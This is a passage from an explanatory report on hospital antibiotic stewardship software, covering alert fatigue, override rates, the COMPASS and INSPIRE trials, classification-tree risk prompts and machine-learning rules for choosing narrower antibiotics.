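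Stewardship software can also exempt the first dose without exempting the whole course. A hospital could release any drug immediately for a patient in shock. For possible sepsis, it could release standard drugs immediately but require a reason for a broader one. Someone would then need to review the exempted orders the next morning. If the exemption depended only on the word "sepsis", doctors could enter it to avoid the restriction, much as doctors in Sydney chose false reasons from a menu. Blood pressure and lactate readings taken directly from the record would be harder to manipulate, but a doctor should still be able to overrule them for a patient who looks sicker than the readings indicate.

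## Alert fatigue, overrides and software left unused

The doctor treating the breathless man with possible sepsis might see a sepsis alert, a stewardship prompt and a warning about his kidneys within a few minutes. A doctor who has learned that most alerts are of little use may close all three unread. With other stewardship software, the problem is that doctors don't open it.

### Why a fairly accurate alert is usually wrong

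Suppose doctors place 1,000 antibiotic orders, of which 50 are inappropriate, and an alert flags 80% of the inappropriate orders and 20% of the rest. It will be right 40 times and wrong 190 times. Only 17% of its warnings are correct, so a doctor who dismisses all of them will be right about five times out of six.

Catching more of the errors would barely raise the share of warnings that are right. Even if the alert caught all 50, it would be right only 50 times out of 240, or 21%. Cutting the share of appropriate orders it wrongly flags from 20% to 4% would make about half of its warnings right (40 out of 78). The original alert would also be right more often if the hospital used it where inappropriate orders are more common. If 300 of the 1,000 orders were inappropriate, it would be right 240 times out of 380, or 63%.

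False alarms cause alert fatigue, which makes doctors more likely to ignore correct warnings and leave errors unfixed. The original alert correctly flags 40 of the 50 bad orders, but if doctors act on only 30% of those warnings, they fix 12 orders. A narrower alert that catches 60% of the bad orders and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones would fire 49 times, 30 of them correctly. If doctors act on 70% of those correct warnings, they fix 21 orders. A hospital that chose between the alerts by how many errors each detects would pick the original, even though it leads doctors to fix fewer orders.

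### Which overrides were justified

In the studies reviewed in *The effectiveness of computerised decision support on antibiotic use in hospitals*, doctors accepted between 40% and 89% of the software's recommendations. They accept more of the recommendations that come from people. *Every antibiotic, every day* reports that teams on surgical, respiratory and medical wards accepted 93.0% to 97.5% of the recommendations made through audit and feedback. Stewards can drop a recommendation that makes no sense for the patient before it reaches the doctor, and doctors find it harder to ignore a colleague than a pop-up.

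An override is not necessarily a mistake. To find out, reviewers have to read the patient's record and judge whether the doctor was right to dismiss the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collects 23 studies that did this for medication alerts of many kinds. The ranges are very wide:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
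|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

These are safety alerts, which warn of harm to the patient being treated. Stewardship alerts are meant to limit antimicrobial use partly for other people's benefit, so there is no obvious reason to expect doctors to follow them more often.

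Two studies show how an override rate can mislead. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney-related alerts. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, so most of the sampled overrides dismissed warnings that doctors should have heeded. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, by contrast, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, so ignoring them was usually sensible. That sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, including several antibiotics, and probably makes the system's alerts as a whole look worse than they were.

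The kidney study also contains some evidence of fatigue. Prescribers who saw more than 20 of the alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who saw fewer. Repetition may have dulled their attention, but they probably also treat the most patients with kidney disease and may have had better reasons to disagree with the alerts.

At Stanford, a pop-up alert asked doctors to reconsider vancomycin after 48 to 72 hours. Smith, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support in the electronic health record*, found that 45% of the alerts concerned patients whose laboratory results supported its use, although the hospital had meant to exclude these patients. Another 10% went to consultants or other clinicians who were not in charge of the patient's care. Doctors deferred 37% of the alerts, mainly in six intensive care units, where interruptions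 are common.

### The COMPASS trial

COMPASS tested software that supported the whole course of antibiotic treatment. Two Swiss hospital groups, in Geneva and Ticino, built it into their electronic records. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* (Catho, Centemero and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. A doctor who ordered an antibiotic had to choose the reason for prescribing it from a list. The software then showed the treatment that local guidelines recommended, which the doctor could reject by giving a reason. After three days, a grey banner marked the prescription "to be re-evaluated". Every quarter, the wards received feedback on the quality of their prescribing.

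The researchers matched 24 wards in pairs and randomised one ward in each pair to the software and the other to the usual stewardship measures. *Impact of interactive computerised decision support for hospital antibiotic use (COMPASS)* (2022) reports on 21,057 admissions:

| | Software wards | Other wards |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an antibiotic | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Days of therapy per admission | 3.2 | 3.5 |
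| Days of therapy per admission with an antibiotic | 7.9 | 8.1 |

The small differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. They analysed first whether an admission involved any antibiotic, then how long treatment lasted if it did. The odds of receiving an antibiotic were 1.12 times as high on the software wards (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.33), and treated patients there had 0.98 times as many days of therapy (0.90 to 1.07). A reduction of more than about 10% in the length of treatment is therefore unlikely.

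A review of 1,195 charts found one improvement, in how often doctors switched eligible patients from a drip to tablets. They switched 87% on the software wards and 76.6% on the other wards. Switching spares patients the risks of a drip but does not change the number of days of therapy.

Doctors used the software at least once in 75.7% of admissions with an antibiotic. Bosetti and colleagues later reported that they used it in one in four, which is closer to the 24.3% of admissions in which nobody used it. In Geneva, doctors used it from the first day of treatment in only 58.9% of admissions. When they started later, the delay averaged 8.9 days, longer than many courses of antibiotics.

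Much of this delay came from the design of the trial. Many patients reached the Geneva software wards with an antibiotic already prescribed in the emergency department, which didn't have the software. At first, doctors had to stop the drug and reorder it to enter these patients in the system, which they saw as a waste of time. A few months later, the developers made the software compulsory for these patients, as it had been in Ticino from the start. Catho and colleagues point out that installing the software throughout a hospital would avoid this problem.

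Late use is probably not the whole explanation, because the compulsory step was poorly suited to reducing days of therapy. It appeared after doctors had decided to treat, and mostly helped them choose a drug. The three-day review was the part most likely to end treatment early, but doctors mostly skipped it. According to Bosetti and colleagues, doctors were also prescribing fairly well to begin with, which left less to improve. In the INSPIRE trials in US hospitals, by contrast, a prompt aimed specifically at the choice of broad-spectrum treatment reduced its use.

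### Tools that doctors rarely opened

An optional system in England, ePAMS+, got little use. It added antibiotic order plans to the prescribing software at two hospitals in one National Health Service trust. Each plan scheduled a review at 48 hours and recorded how sure the first doctor was of an infection, using labels adapted from the Antibiotic Review Kit. Weir, Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *A complex ePrescribing antimicrobial stewardship-based (ePAMS+) intervention for hospitals*, found only 28 review records among 600 admissions, and only 16 of those records contained any information about a review or a decision to stop antibiotics.

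Doctors could ignore ePAMS+ because the usual medication list still worked. The order plans were in a different menu, left out some antibiotics and offered some default doses that doctors rarely used. A doctor who wanted amoxicillin and clarithromycin together, a common pair for pneumonia, had to order and sign for one before starting on the other. Some staff considered this dangerous because an interruption between the two orders could leave the second drug unordered.

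The launch also went badly. Staff shortages were severe, and in October 2022 the trust declared the highest level of emergency. Nobody put up notices on the wards, none of the clinicians interviewed had taken the online course, and the 14 wards logged only 11 training sessions in total. Weir and colleagues collected data for only about a month after ePAMS+ went live on the first wards, so use might have grown later. They were testing whether a full trial was feasible, not whether ePAMS+ reduced antibiotic use. Uptake was too low for them to build their planned measure of how closely staff followed the system.

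Several doctors liked the idea, and one called prescribing through ePAMS+ "just as easy" as the normal way. But a doctor in the busy assessment unit had to do the work of starting the order plan, while the benefit went to a colleague on another ward, who would see the reminder two days later.

Western Australia tried a similar tool, Antimicrobial Pathways, on a much larger scale. It began with a one-year pilot in Geraldton in 2022 and spread to 46 country hospitals, according to *In conversation with John Shanks Kraken Coding*, Digital Health CRC's interview with the developer. Digital Health CRC's *Evaluation of the Western Australia Country Health Service's Anti-Microbial Stewardship decision support*, conducted with the health service, reports that appropriate prescribing and guideline compliance improved significantly at services that adopted the tool. It also found that uptake was limited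 and concentrated in smaller and remote sites. Nearly three-quarters of sites had little or no sustained use, according to Yesil's (2026) summary of the evaluation, *Digital Prescribing Tool Faces Hospital Adoption Hurdles*.

WA Country Health Service's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Policy* requires its hospitals to use the tool or an approved alternative to guide antibiotic prescribing. A written requirement evidently has much less effect than one built into the order form. The improvements at sites where staff used the tool are also hard to interpret, because those sites tended to have a pharmacist or senior doctor who promoted it and who might have improved prescribing without it.

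Easier access to guidelines doesn't seem to be enough either. A trial at six hospitals in Laos, *Adherence to smartphone-delivered antimicrobial prescribing guidelines in hospitals in Lao PDR*, compared a phone app and training with the same guidelines on paper. Only 25.6% of prescriptions for hospital patients followed the guidelines with the app, compared with 17.0% with paper. Hospitals received the app at different times, and prescribing was changing anyway. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.9), so the app may have helped somewhat or not at all.

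### Average effects and uptake

Decision support has been similarly disappointing elsewhere in medicine. According to Bosetti and colleagues, Kwan and colleagues analysed 122 studies, most of them controlled trials, and found that such software increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Effects varied widely between studies.

Uptake may explain part of this. Kouri and colleagues found that only 12.4% of studies reported how often clinicians used the software. Where studies did report it, clinicians used the software 34.2% of the time. If a tool helps only when someone uses it, its average effect is

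uptake × effect when used

At 34% uptake, a tool that improved care by 17 percentage points whenever clinicians used it would show an average gain of 5.8 points. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two reviews covered different studies and clinicians may use a tool mainly in cases where it helps. But if a trial doesn't report uptake, readers can't easily tell whether a poor result means the advice was bad and the rules need changing, or that nobody saw good advice because it was in the wrong place on the screen.

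For antibiotics, a meta-analysis by Baysari and colleagues found that hospital patients were 1.49 times as likely to get appropriate treatment with decision support (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.08). The ratio was about the same in the better studies (1.53), but its interval, 0.96 to 2.44, was consistent with no effect. The research base is also weak. Another review that Bosetti and colleagues cite found that 82% of 825 stewardship studies relied on before-and-after comparisons.

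Early use may be a poor guide to later use. For *Strategies and outcomes of CDSS implementation for antimicrobial stewardship in hospital settings*, Giordano, Durand and colleagues (2026) screened 2,189 papers and found only 12 that described how hospitals had introduced antibiotic software. Adoption generally started slowly and then improved. The 2017 review mentioned above includes a system that doctors used for 23% of antibiotic prescriptions in its first phase, 38% in its second and 87% in its third. However, hospitals that abandon a tool are less likely to publish a paper about introducing it, so the average tool probably does worse than these.

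### Force or persuasion

The COMPASS researchers required doctors to open the software when ordering a drug, because it couldn't be expected to work if nobody used it. They left the three-day review optional so that a missed click would never end a patient's treatment. Doctors opened the software as required but neglected the review. Catho and colleagues concluded that researchers should decide carefully which parts must be mandatory.

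The argument for making steps mandatory is that tired doctors skip optional ones first, as happened with ePAMS+, and tired doctors are the most likely to miss an unnecessary prescription. The Antibiotic Review Kit trial also provides weak evidence that automatic expiry of prescriptions does not increase deaths.

The case for persuasion is that doctors resent being blocked, and that approval rules have led to false answers and late doses at some hospitals. Smith and colleagues warn that obstacles meant to make the wrong choice harder may backfire. Supporters can also point out that compulsion guarantees only that doctors see the advice. In COMPASS, three-quarters of treated patients had a doctor who used the software, but antibiotic use didn't fall.

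A hospital can require a doctor to look at advice, to answer it or to obey it, though both sides tend to treat compulsion as all or nothing. At Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, doctors have had to look since September 2011, because ordering piperacillin-tazobactam or a carbapenem automatically opens the advice program. *Mortality Benefits of Antibiotic Computerised Decision Support System* describes this arrangement. There is some evidence for also requiring an answer. Roshanov and colleagues compared 162 randomised trials of decision support and found that successful systems were more likely to require doctors to give a reason for overriding advice. The trials did not randomise that feature, so something else about those systems may explain their success, but the result fits the effect of justification prompts in Boston and Los Angeles.

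The software could handle a missed three-day review the same way. The drug would continue, but the next time the doctor opened the patient's orders, the software would require them to stop the drug, change it or give a reason for continuing. This would prevent treatment from lapsing and make the review harder to overlook. It would also add another interruption, so it would be worth doing only for patients whose treatment is reasonably likely to need changing.

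### Fewer alerts, easier actions and other people

Most remedies try to raise the share of alerts that deserve a response. At Stanford, Smith and colleagues switched off the vancomycin alert for patients whose recent cultures from normally sterile sites had grown MRSA, a resistant bacterium that vancomycin treats. They also removed it from the intensive care units, where stewards had other ways to review treatment. Both changes addressed faults the researchers had measured, but they did not report whether doctors stopped vancomycin more often afterwards.

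Another approach is to put an alert where errors are common. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes one for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. Before the alert, 7% of patients received the best drug for the recommended time, so few alerts were unnecessary. The share rose to 30% afterward. Supportive care, which the alert was not expected to affect, barely changed (66% before and 71% after), so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation for the rise.

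Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond to the sinusitis alert. At that speed, the 190 false alarms in the earlier example would take about 22 minutes in total. The lost time is therefore a smaller problem than doctors getting into the habit of dismissing alerts because so many are false.

Software can also make the recommended action easier. Doctors who saw Stanford's alert to reconsider vancomycin originally had to close it before they could stop the drug, so the hospital added a button for stopping the drug directly from the alert. Catho and colleagues used a grey banner that called for a review without proposing an action. They thought doctors might have responded better to a message that a pneumonia patient had been treated for more than five days, with a link to stop the drug.

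Removing the old way of ordering can matter as much as improving the new one. Stanford also built an order panel to discourage needless *C. difficile* tests, but found that doctors rarely used it because they could still order the test separately, so the hospital removed the separate order. Users could also bypass ePAMS+, but its developers could not close the usual route without affecting children and outpatients, whom the study didn't cover.

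Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut set its 72-hour antibiotic review alert to appear only between 7 am and 4.30 pm, when a doctor enters or changes an order (Ackley, Kuti and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of an electronic antibiotic time-out best practice alert on antibiotic use*). These hours make it more likely that the patient's own team will make the decision, but a treatment that reaches 72 hours in the evening has to wait until morning. Doctors could also postpone the next alert for a patient whose treatment should not change (Ackley, Bilinskaya and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of Prescriber Interaction with an Electronic Antibiotic Time-out Best Practice Alert*).

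Some hospitals have stopped relying on the prescriber. *Optimization of Antibiotic Time-Outs Within a Health System* (Long, Revolinski and Daniels, 2021) describes a US health system that began asking doctors to review antibiotics in 2018 and brought in pharmacists when few reviews were completed. In outpatient care, researchers tested a version of their respiratory infection tool for nurses because prescribers made little use of it. *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Tiase, Tovar and colleagues, 2026) examines the nurse version. Reassigning the work gives it to someone with time set aside for it, but loses much of the saving in staff that made software attractive.

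Hospitals could avoid some of these repairs by studying how doctors work before building the software. Only five of the 12 studies that Giordano and colleagues reviewed reported any such assessment, for example a user survey or a workflow analysis. Workshops with staff can miss some needs. The ePAMS+ team held them during development, but learned that doctors needed to order two antibiotics at once only after the software was in use on the wards.

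## Prompts that show a patient's own risk of resistant infection: the INSPIRE trials, 2017 to 2026

In COMPASS, doctors had to take an extra step for every antibiotic order. The INSPIRE trials tested a prompt that appears only when a doctor orders a broad-spectrum drug for a patient who is unlikely to need it. The trials took place in hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital company in the United States.

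Doctors often choose a broad-spectrum antibiotic for empiric treatment because they fear a resistant germ. "We're nervous," said Shruti Gohil, who led the trials, in CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship prompt linked to improved antibiotic prescribing in 2 trials*. The prompt shows doctors how likely their patient is to have such a germ.

### From the order to the recommendation

Suppose the breathless man with heart failure does seem to have pneumonia, and his doctor orders vancomycin and cefepime. The order entry system requires a reason for every antibiotic, and the doctor selects pneumonia. The software then estimates his risk of MRSA, which vancomycin targets, and of *Pseudomonas*, which cefepime targets. For a carbapenem, it would estimate the combined risk of resistant *Pseudomonas* and of gut bacteria with ESBLs, enzymes that break down many common antibiotics.

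A prompt appears only if the risk is below 10%. It recommends a standard drug, and one click replaces the order with ceftriaxone. The doctor can decline for any reason. The software checks orders in emergency departments and on general wards during the first 72 hours, but not in intensive care.

A doctor might try to avoid the prompt by entering "sepsis" as the reason for the order. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, explain that doctors who entered sepsis also had to name the suspected organ system, if they knew it. The first trial report, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues' *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024), gives no sign of relabelling. With or without the prompts, doctors had entered pneumonia as the reason for about 80% of patients discharged with that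 diagnosis. The researchers also selected patients by discharge diagnosis, so a broad drug ordered under another label still counted.

The software saves each estimate in the patient's record. Gohil and colleagues believe this reassured doctors who worried about being blamed if a culture later grew a resistant germ, because the record would show that the estimated risk had been low.

### How classification trees estimate the risk

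The estimates come from classification trees. To build one, a program uses the records of past patients to find the question that best separates those who had the resistant germ from those who did not. It then does the same within each group, and stops when further questions add little. A new patient's estimated risk is the share of past patients in the same final group who had the germ.

An invented example with 10,000 past pneumonia patients, 200 of whom had MRSA, might end with three groups:

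| Answers | Patients | With MRSA | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has carried MRSA before | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Has not carried it, but was recently in hospital | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |
| Neither | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |

With this tree, a vancomycin order would trigger the prompt for everyone except patients who had carried MRSA before.

The researchers built a separate tree for each germ in each type of infection, using records of 927,008 patients in total. More than 60 variables were available for the trees, including age, earlier hospital and nursing home stays, past antibiotics, other illnesses, laboratory results on admission, and how often the hospital's own cultures grew the germ. A history of resistant bacteria was the most consistent predictor, either alone or with a few other variables. The trees are therefore simpler than the list of variables suggests, and a doctor could check most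 of the basis for a prediction against the patient's chart.

The records cover only HCA hospitals. A patient who carried MRSA at another company's hospital could be placed in the wrong group, and a doctor who learns of that history from the patient has a good reason to decline the recommendation. The trees also count bacteria living harmlessly in the airway or bladder, which tends to make the estimates too high.

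The software classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low risk, and fewer than 2% of those patients later had a culture that grew a resistant germ. For urinary infections, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues' *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) reports figures of more than 94% and fewer than 6%. Since nearly all patients fall below the cut-off, the trees mainly identify the few who don't.

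### Results in four infections

The pneumonia and urinary infection trials ran together in 59 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 29 hospitals to the prompts and 30 to routine stewardship. They compared 18 months before the prompts, from April 2017, with 15 months of full use, from April 2019 to June 2020. The trials of skin and abdominal infections ran together in 92 hospitals and compared the 12 months before the prompts with 12 months after. Their data span January 2019 to December 2023 but leave out January 2020 to July 2022 because of the pandemic.

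The main outcome was days of therapy with broad-spectrum drugs ("extended-spectrum" in the trials) during the first three days in hospital. The skin results below come from *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (2025), and the abdominal results from CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*.

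| Infection | Patients | Broad-spectrum days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, routine hospitals | The same, prompt hospitals | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 633.0 before, 615.2 after | 613.9 before, 428.5 after | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.78) |
| Urinary | 127,403 | 431.1 before, 446.0 after | 392.2 before, 326.0 after | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.89) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 118,562 | 511.5 before, 488.7 after | 496.2 before, 359.1 after | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.79) |
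| Abdominal | 198,480 | 519.4 before, 499.6 after | 518.9 before, 349.6 after | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.71) |

The rate ratio divides the change at the prompt hospitals by the change at the routine hospitals. In pneumonia, use fell to 0.70 of its earlier level at the prompt hospitals and to 0.97 at the routine hospitals, giving a rate ratio of 0.72, or a 28% reduction.

The share of pneumonia patients who received any broad-spectrum drug in those three days fell from 50.0% to 38.1% at the prompt hospitals and from 51.5% to 50.1% at the others. About one patient in ten avoided these drugs because of the program. Many others still received them unnecessarily, since fewer than 4% of the patients with cultures had a germ that required one.

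These effects are large for stewardship software, and the confidence intervals are narrow. However, the four results are not fully independent, because each pair of trials used the same hospitals, and doctors who got used to the prompt for one infection may have responded differently to it for the other. The skin trial's main measure also excluded vancomycin, so its result is not directly comparable with the pneumonia result.

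### Most doctors declined the prompt

Doctors saw the prompt for 4,718 pneumonia patients and switched 591 (12.5%) to a standard drug. They switched 10.3% of patients in the urinary trial, 9.5% in the skin trial and 12.2% in the abdominal trial. A hospital that judged the prompt by its override rate would probably have turned it off.

Most of the reduction came from what doctors chose before any prompt appeared. Doctors at the prompt hospitals initially chose a broad drug for 26.1% of pneumonia patients, compared with 35.5% at the routine hospitals. At the routine hospitals' rate, about 2,150 more patients at the prompt hospitals would have had an initial order for a broad drug, more than three times the number whose doctors changed the order when prompted.

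Doctors may have learned from a few prompts that resistant germs are rarer than they had thought. But the hospitals using the prompts also taught doctors how the estimates worked and how often local cultures grew resistant germs. These hospitals had a visit from the lead investigators and monthly coaching calls, compared with quarterly calls for the routine hospitals. Their stewards got reports on individual clinicians' prescribing and could discuss the figures with those clinicians. Peer comparison, a form of this feedback, had reduced prescribing on its own in the Boston and Los Angeles trial.

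Gohil and colleagues think the prompt caused most of the reduction, because use fell within three months and education usually takes longer to work. In an editorial that CIDRAP describes, Shinya Hasegawa and Daniel Livorsi conclude from the low switching rates that the alerts directly caused only a small part of it. Both views may be right if the prompt worked mainly by changing clinicians' later orders. The trials compared the whole package with routine stewardship, so they can't isolate the prompt's effect, and a hospital that installs the prompt alone may not see a 28% reduction.

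Other hospitals may also lack some of HCA's advantages, such as its central store of patient data for building and updating the trees. Of the 138 hospitals eligible for the first two trials, 79 declined to take part, so those that joined may have been unusually willing to change. Where resistance is more common, the prompt will apply to fewer patients, because fewer will have a risk below 10%.

### After the third day, and in patients with cancer

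Prompts that act only in the first three days seem to reduce broad-spectrum antibiotic use later in the stay too, rather than simply postponing it. CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports an analysis of 413,901 patients from the four trials who stayed at least three days. After day three, broad-spectrum use was 22% lower with the prompts in pneumonia, 11% lower in urinary infections, and 23% lower in both skin and abdominal infections.

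Before the prompts, doctors had started 79% to 94% of the broad-spectrum drugs in the first three days. Doctors are likely to stay with a narrow first choice, just as they do with a broad one. Stewards have traditionally put much of their effort into de-escalation, but these results suggest that they could achieve more by influencing the first order.

Patients with cancer are a harder test for the prompts because their immune systems may be weak and doctors are especially reluctant to give them narrower-spectrum drugs. The 2026 analysis covers 36,861 patients with cancer from the four trials. Before the prompts, between 54.7% and 73.3% of them received a broad-spectrum drug, depending on the infection and the group of hospitals. The program reduced use of these drugs by 27% in pneumonia (95% confidence interval 20% to 34%), 24% in urinary infections (16% to 32%), 24% in abdominal infections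 (16% to 31%) and 17% in skin infections (8% to 26%). Deaths in hospital, readmissions and transfers to intensive care were similar in the two groups of hospitals.

The analysis provides little information about patients with severe neutropenia, who are at greatest risk because they have almost none of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. They made up only 2% to 6% of the patients with cancer, too few to show whether the program changed their treatment or was safe for them.

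### How much harm the trials could have missed

The trials monitored safety mainly through length of stay and transfers to intensive care. In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means patients at the prompt hospitals went to intensive care at a higher rate than expected from the earlier period and the routine hospitals.

| Infection | Hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21) |
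| Urinary | 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.12) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.31) |
| Abdominal | 1.10 (90% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.23) |

None of these results shows that the program harmed patients, but three of the four lean toward harm. How reassuring they are depends on how large an increase in harm would be acceptable. In the pneumonia trial, 6.9% of patients at the routine hospitals went to intensive care. A relative increase of 21%, the upper end of the interval, would mean about 14 more transfers per 1,000 patients. This evidence is enough to call the program safe if 20 more transfers per 1,000 would be acceptable, but not if the limit is 5.

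The skin trial's result was "no evidence of inferiority", which is weaker than evidence that the program is no worse. CIDRAP reports that the abdominal trial's result for intensive care was indeterminate. The length-of-stay results were more reassuring, with hazard ratios close to 1 in all four trials.

The main pneumonia and urinary analyses also left out patients who moved to intensive care within two days of admission, when it might become obvious that a first drug had failed. Gohil and colleagues repeated the pneumonia analysis with the second-day transfers included, and again with each death counted as a transfer. The results barely changed. Doctors at the prompt hospitals also switched a slightly smaller share of pneumonia patients from a standard drug to a broader one (10.8%, compared with 11.9% at the routine hospitals). If the standard drugs had often failed, that share would probably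 have been higher at the prompt hospitals.

None of the four trials measured resistance as an outcome. They show that doctors used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, and the benefit to later patients is an inference from that reduction.

### Why INSPIRE succeeded where COMPASS did not

The results differ partly because the trials measured different things. COMPASS measured total days of therapy, so a switch from cefepime to ceftriaxone would not have changed its main result. At the INSPIRE prompt hospitals, use of broad drugs fell but use of standard ones rose, so INSPIRE might have looked much less successful by COMPASS's measure.

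The American hospitals also had more room to improve than the Swiss ones, because half of their pneumonia patients were getting broad-spectrum antibiotics although very few needed them.

The design of the software probably mattered too. INSPIRE's prompt also ran in the emergency department, which the COMPASS software in Geneva did not cover. INSPIRE's prompt interrupted only orders that were probably too broad and offered a one-click replacement, whereas COMPASS applied to every antibiotic order and left its three-day review optional.

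Feedback is a less convincing explanation because COMPASS also had it, though only for whole wards, while INSPIRE's stewards could discuss the figures with individual clinicians. The two projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference was decisive.

### What a 10% cut-off implies

An expert panel recommended the 10% cut-off. In the formula used earlier for TREAT's charge, a broad drug is worth giving when the chance of needing it exceeds (c + s)/B, where c is the drug's extra harm to the patient, s its extra harm to other people, and B the benefit of covering a resistant germ. Setting the threshold at 10% gives

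B = 10 × (c + s)

The benefit of covering a resistant infection is then at most ten times the combined drawbacks of broad treatment. The ratio could be lower because the software recommends a standard drug when the risk is just below 10% but makes no recommendation above 10%, so the panel did not necessarily think broad treatment was right at that higher risk.

The cut-off does not reveal how much of the cost is shared. If B is 100 days of healthy life, c and s must add up to 10 days, but any split gives the same prompt:

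| Harm to the patient (c) | Harm to others (s) | Threshold if only the patient counted | Average effect of a standard drug on a patient with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8 days | 2% | Loses 3 days |
| 6 days | 4 days | 6% | Gains 1 day |
| 10 days | 0 days | 10% | Gains 5 days |

The prompt is a shared-good constraint for the patient in the first row, but in the last row it is ordinary good care that a doctor would follow even without caring about later patients. Gohil and colleagues justify the prompt largely by harms to the person treated, such as *C. difficile* and later resistant infections, which belong in c, but they do not put a value on either cost.

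They also suggest that 10% may be too cautious. National guidance accepts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an older drug for urinary infections, where up to 20% of local bacteria resist it. But a higher threshold suits milder infections, so it does not automatically apply to patients ill enough to be in hospital. Raising the cut-off would also change little, since about 95% of the patients with urinary infections were already below 10%.

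Using the same 10% threshold for every patient is a more serious limitation. An ineffective first drug is far more dangerous for patients with severe neutropenia, so their threshold should be lower. Among those with pneumonia in the cancer analysis, cultures grew *Pseudomonas* in 28 of 434, or about 6%. That is below the threshold, yet national guidance calls for a drug that covers *Pseudomonas* when such patients have a fever. In the trials, doctors had to resolve this conflict themselves and could decline the prompt.

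### Sacrifice or correction?

For most pneumonia patients, the prompt seems to correct doctors' overestimate of risk. Fewer than 2% of those classed as low risk had a resistant germ. Even in the first row of the table, where most of the harm falls on other people, a patient with a risk below 2% does better on average with the standard drug. Doctors also began to choose standard drugs before any prompt appeared, which would make sense if they had come to see resistant germs as less likely.

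The answer is less clear for urinary infections. Up to 6% of the low-risk patients had a resistant germ, so more of them may have given up a small expected benefit. Whether they did depends on c and on how much a few days of the wrong drug harms a patient with a urinary infection.

Averages also hide differences between patients. Someone with a 9% risk gets the same recommendation as someone with a 1% risk, but is much more likely to be worse off as a result. A prompt that shows the estimate itself, not just that it is below 10%, lets the doctor treat the two differently.

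In conference slides, Gohil (2024) describes the new practice as starting narrow and broadening if needed, and calls the delay in broadening safe "for the vast majority". The exceptions are patients who have a resistant germ and are too sick to wait for the culture result. As many as 20 in every 1,000 low-risk pneumonia patients may have such a germ, though most of them will probably not be that sick. Nobody can identify the exceptions in advance, and a standard drug may still have been the better choice for each of them given what was known, but they suffer most of the harm when it fails.

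## Machine-learning models that recommend narrower antibiotics, 2019 to 2026

INSPIRE's risk trees estimate a patient's chance of having certain resistant bacteria and compare it with a fixed cut-off. Other machine-learning systems estimate how likely each of several drugs is to work against the infection, then apply a rule to choose among them. The rule matters as much as the predictions because it sets how much extra risk of treatment failure is acceptable in exchange for a narrower drug.

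### How the same predictions lead to different drugs

The table gives invented predictions for two women with bladder infections. Ciprofloxacin is the broad-spectrum option.

| | Nitrofurantoin works | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole works | Ciprofloxacin works | Choice at w = 1 | Choice at w = 0.9 | Choice at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 88% | 76% | 95% | Ciprofloxacin | Nitrofurantoin | Nitrofurantoin |
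| Second woman | 62% | 55% | 93% | Ciprofloxacin | Ciprofloxacin | Nitrofurantoin |

The choices follow a rule from Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. It gives each drug a score and picks the highest:

score = w × (chance that the drug works) + (1 − w) × (1 for a narrow drug, 0 for a broad one)

When w is 1, only the chance of the drug working counts, so both women get ciprofloxacin. As w falls, narrowness counts for more, and a woman gets ciprofloxacin only if its chance of working exceeds nitrofurantoin's by more than (1 − w)/w, which is 11 percentage points when w is 0.9 and 43 when w is 0.7.

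If ciprofloxacin works against every germ that nitrofurantoin does, that gap is the chance that only the broad drug will work. The ratio (1 − w)/w is then the threshold for that chance, equivalent to the (c + s)/B derived earlier from TREAT's charge for resistance. A weight of 0.9 gives a threshold of about 11%, close to INSPIRE's 10% cut-off. At a weight of 0.7, the second woman gets a drug with a 38% chance of failing, which might be tolerable in a mild bladder infection but would be reckless in sepsis.

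Boominathan and colleagues let users set the weight by choosing from a range of policies. They also tested a simpler rule, which sets a cut-off for each drug and picks the narrowest drug that meets its cut-off. Doctors may find this rule easier to follow, but it does not distinguish between a drug that barely meets its cut-off and one that is almost certain to work.

### Replaying old prescriptions

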